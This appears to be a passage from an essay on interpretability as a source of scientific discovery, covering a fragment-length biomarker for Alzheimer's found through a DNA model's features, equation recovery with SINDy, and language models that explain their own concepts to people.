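*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a hypothesis drawn from a network's features and tested on new patients. The network, Pleiades, has 7 billion parameters and reads DNA together with chemical marks called methylation. A classifier built on it detects Alzheimer's disease from loose DNA fragments in the blood. Nine sparse autoencoder features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to the disease.

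Fragment length was already a known signal in cancer research, so the hypothesis was new only for Alzheimer's. Goodfire tested it without the network. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of DNA, kept 11 of these 2,478 measurements, and trained a logistic regression on 81 people. They then applied the regression to 25 people from a separate study, and did the same for two known types of signal.

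| Information used | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, but the intervals overlap too much to conclude that it is better than methylation. Differences in how clinics collected or stored the samples could also affect fragment length. The final classifier was no better than guessing at detecting Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), so it is less likely to be detecting a general sign of brain disease, but a problem with the samples is still possible. Goodfire presents the result as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first and says that establishing a biological mechanism would take experiments.

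That is a reasonable claim. Studying the network led the researchers to a measurement they had not expected to matter, and anyone with blood samples can now test it without access to Pleiades. If larger studies confirm the signal, it will not matter much whether the nine features fully explain the classifier.

### Recovering equations

Some knowledge is most useful as a formula. Symbolic regression searches for a short equation that fits data or reproduces a network's outputs. *Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) describes two main approaches. Genetic programming builds formulas from pieces such as addition, multiplication and sine, and keeps modifying the ones that work best. Sparse regression starts with a fixed library of possible terms and looks for the few that the formula needs.

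The best-known sparse method, SINDy, looks for equations of change. For a quantity x with the library 1, x and x², it fits

dx/dt = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x².

Suppose the first fit gives 0.1 − 2.1x + 0.03x². Dropping every term whose coefficient is below 0.2 in magnitude and fitting again leaves about −2x, which describes exponential decay. The same threshold would also remove a real effect with a coefficient of 0.1. Vinuesa and colleagues accept some loss of accuracy in return for simplicity. They point out that Galileo's constant acceleration ignores air resistance, which physicists could add once they had the simple law.

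The method also needs suitable variables. If the data are a video of a pendulum, an autoencoder with a narrow middle layer can compress each frame to two numbers, ideally the angle and its rate of change. SINDy can then search for an equation relating them. But the autoencoder may find other numbers that describe the frames equally well and make the equation harder to recognise. If it stored u = eˣ instead of x, the decay dx/dt = −2x would become du/dt = −2u ln u, which the library of 1, u and u² cannot express. Researchers therefore often train the autoencoder and the equation together, to favour variables with simple equations.

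According to Vinuesa and colleagues, sparse regression has produced new models of turbulence, plasmas and flows in the oceans and atmosphere. Those models came from fitting equations to data, not from extracting equations that a network had already learned. A network makes the search for an equation easier in some ways, since researchers can query it for any input and it may smooth out noise. But the equation then describes the network, including its errors. For example, the law of gravity implied by Vafa and colleagues' orbit model changed with the slice of data. Fitting the equation separately on several slices would catch this failure. Researchers can estimate how often an extraction method succeeds by training networks on data from known equations and counting how many it recovers. To test a previously unknown law, they need new measurements outside the range of the original data.

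### Having the model teach

The grandmasters learned from fixed examples and could not ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their moves, but people can have a conversation with a language model. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should actively help people understand it over several turns, by keeping track of what they know and where they are confused. In the paper's example, a chess program built on a language model detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It introduces a new word, "super_chess_37", for a concept that has no name, and sets puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone.

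A new word lets the player and the program discuss the concept before anyone can define it. The idea builds on work that adds a word to a language model's vocabulary to stand for one of the model's own concepts. Parisini and colleagues measure conflicts between known concepts, and these conflicts could suggest where such a word is needed.

The main weakness is that a model's explanation of itself may be wrong. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour, so where safety is at stake they recommend methods that inspect the internals directly. They also suggest combining the two by asking the model to explain itself while researchers change its activations. If the model attributes a move to "super_chess_37" but still plays it after researchers remove the direction representing that concept, either the explanation is wrong or the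 concept is also represented elsewhere in the network.

Success is hard to measure because each person has a different conversation, and their replies shape the explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people for some tests, but still consider performance on a real task essential. As with AlphaZero's student network, a language model's improvement after a lesson shows that the lesson contains something learnable, but not that a person can learn it.

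To find out whether people have learned, researchers could test them before the lessons and again some weeks later, on new problems and without the model's help. A comparison group should spend the same time with the model's answers but without the explanations. If the taught group rises from 25% to 47% and the comparison group from 25% to 37%, the explanations account for 10 of the 22 points. Even if the comparison group stays at 25%, each group needs about 70 answers for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the grandmasters' gain. In practice each group needs more, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

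A separate test should measure what people have learned about the model. They could predict its move in positions they have not seen. Including some positions where the concept does not apply would help identify people who have only learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero, because they would predict strange moves there too.
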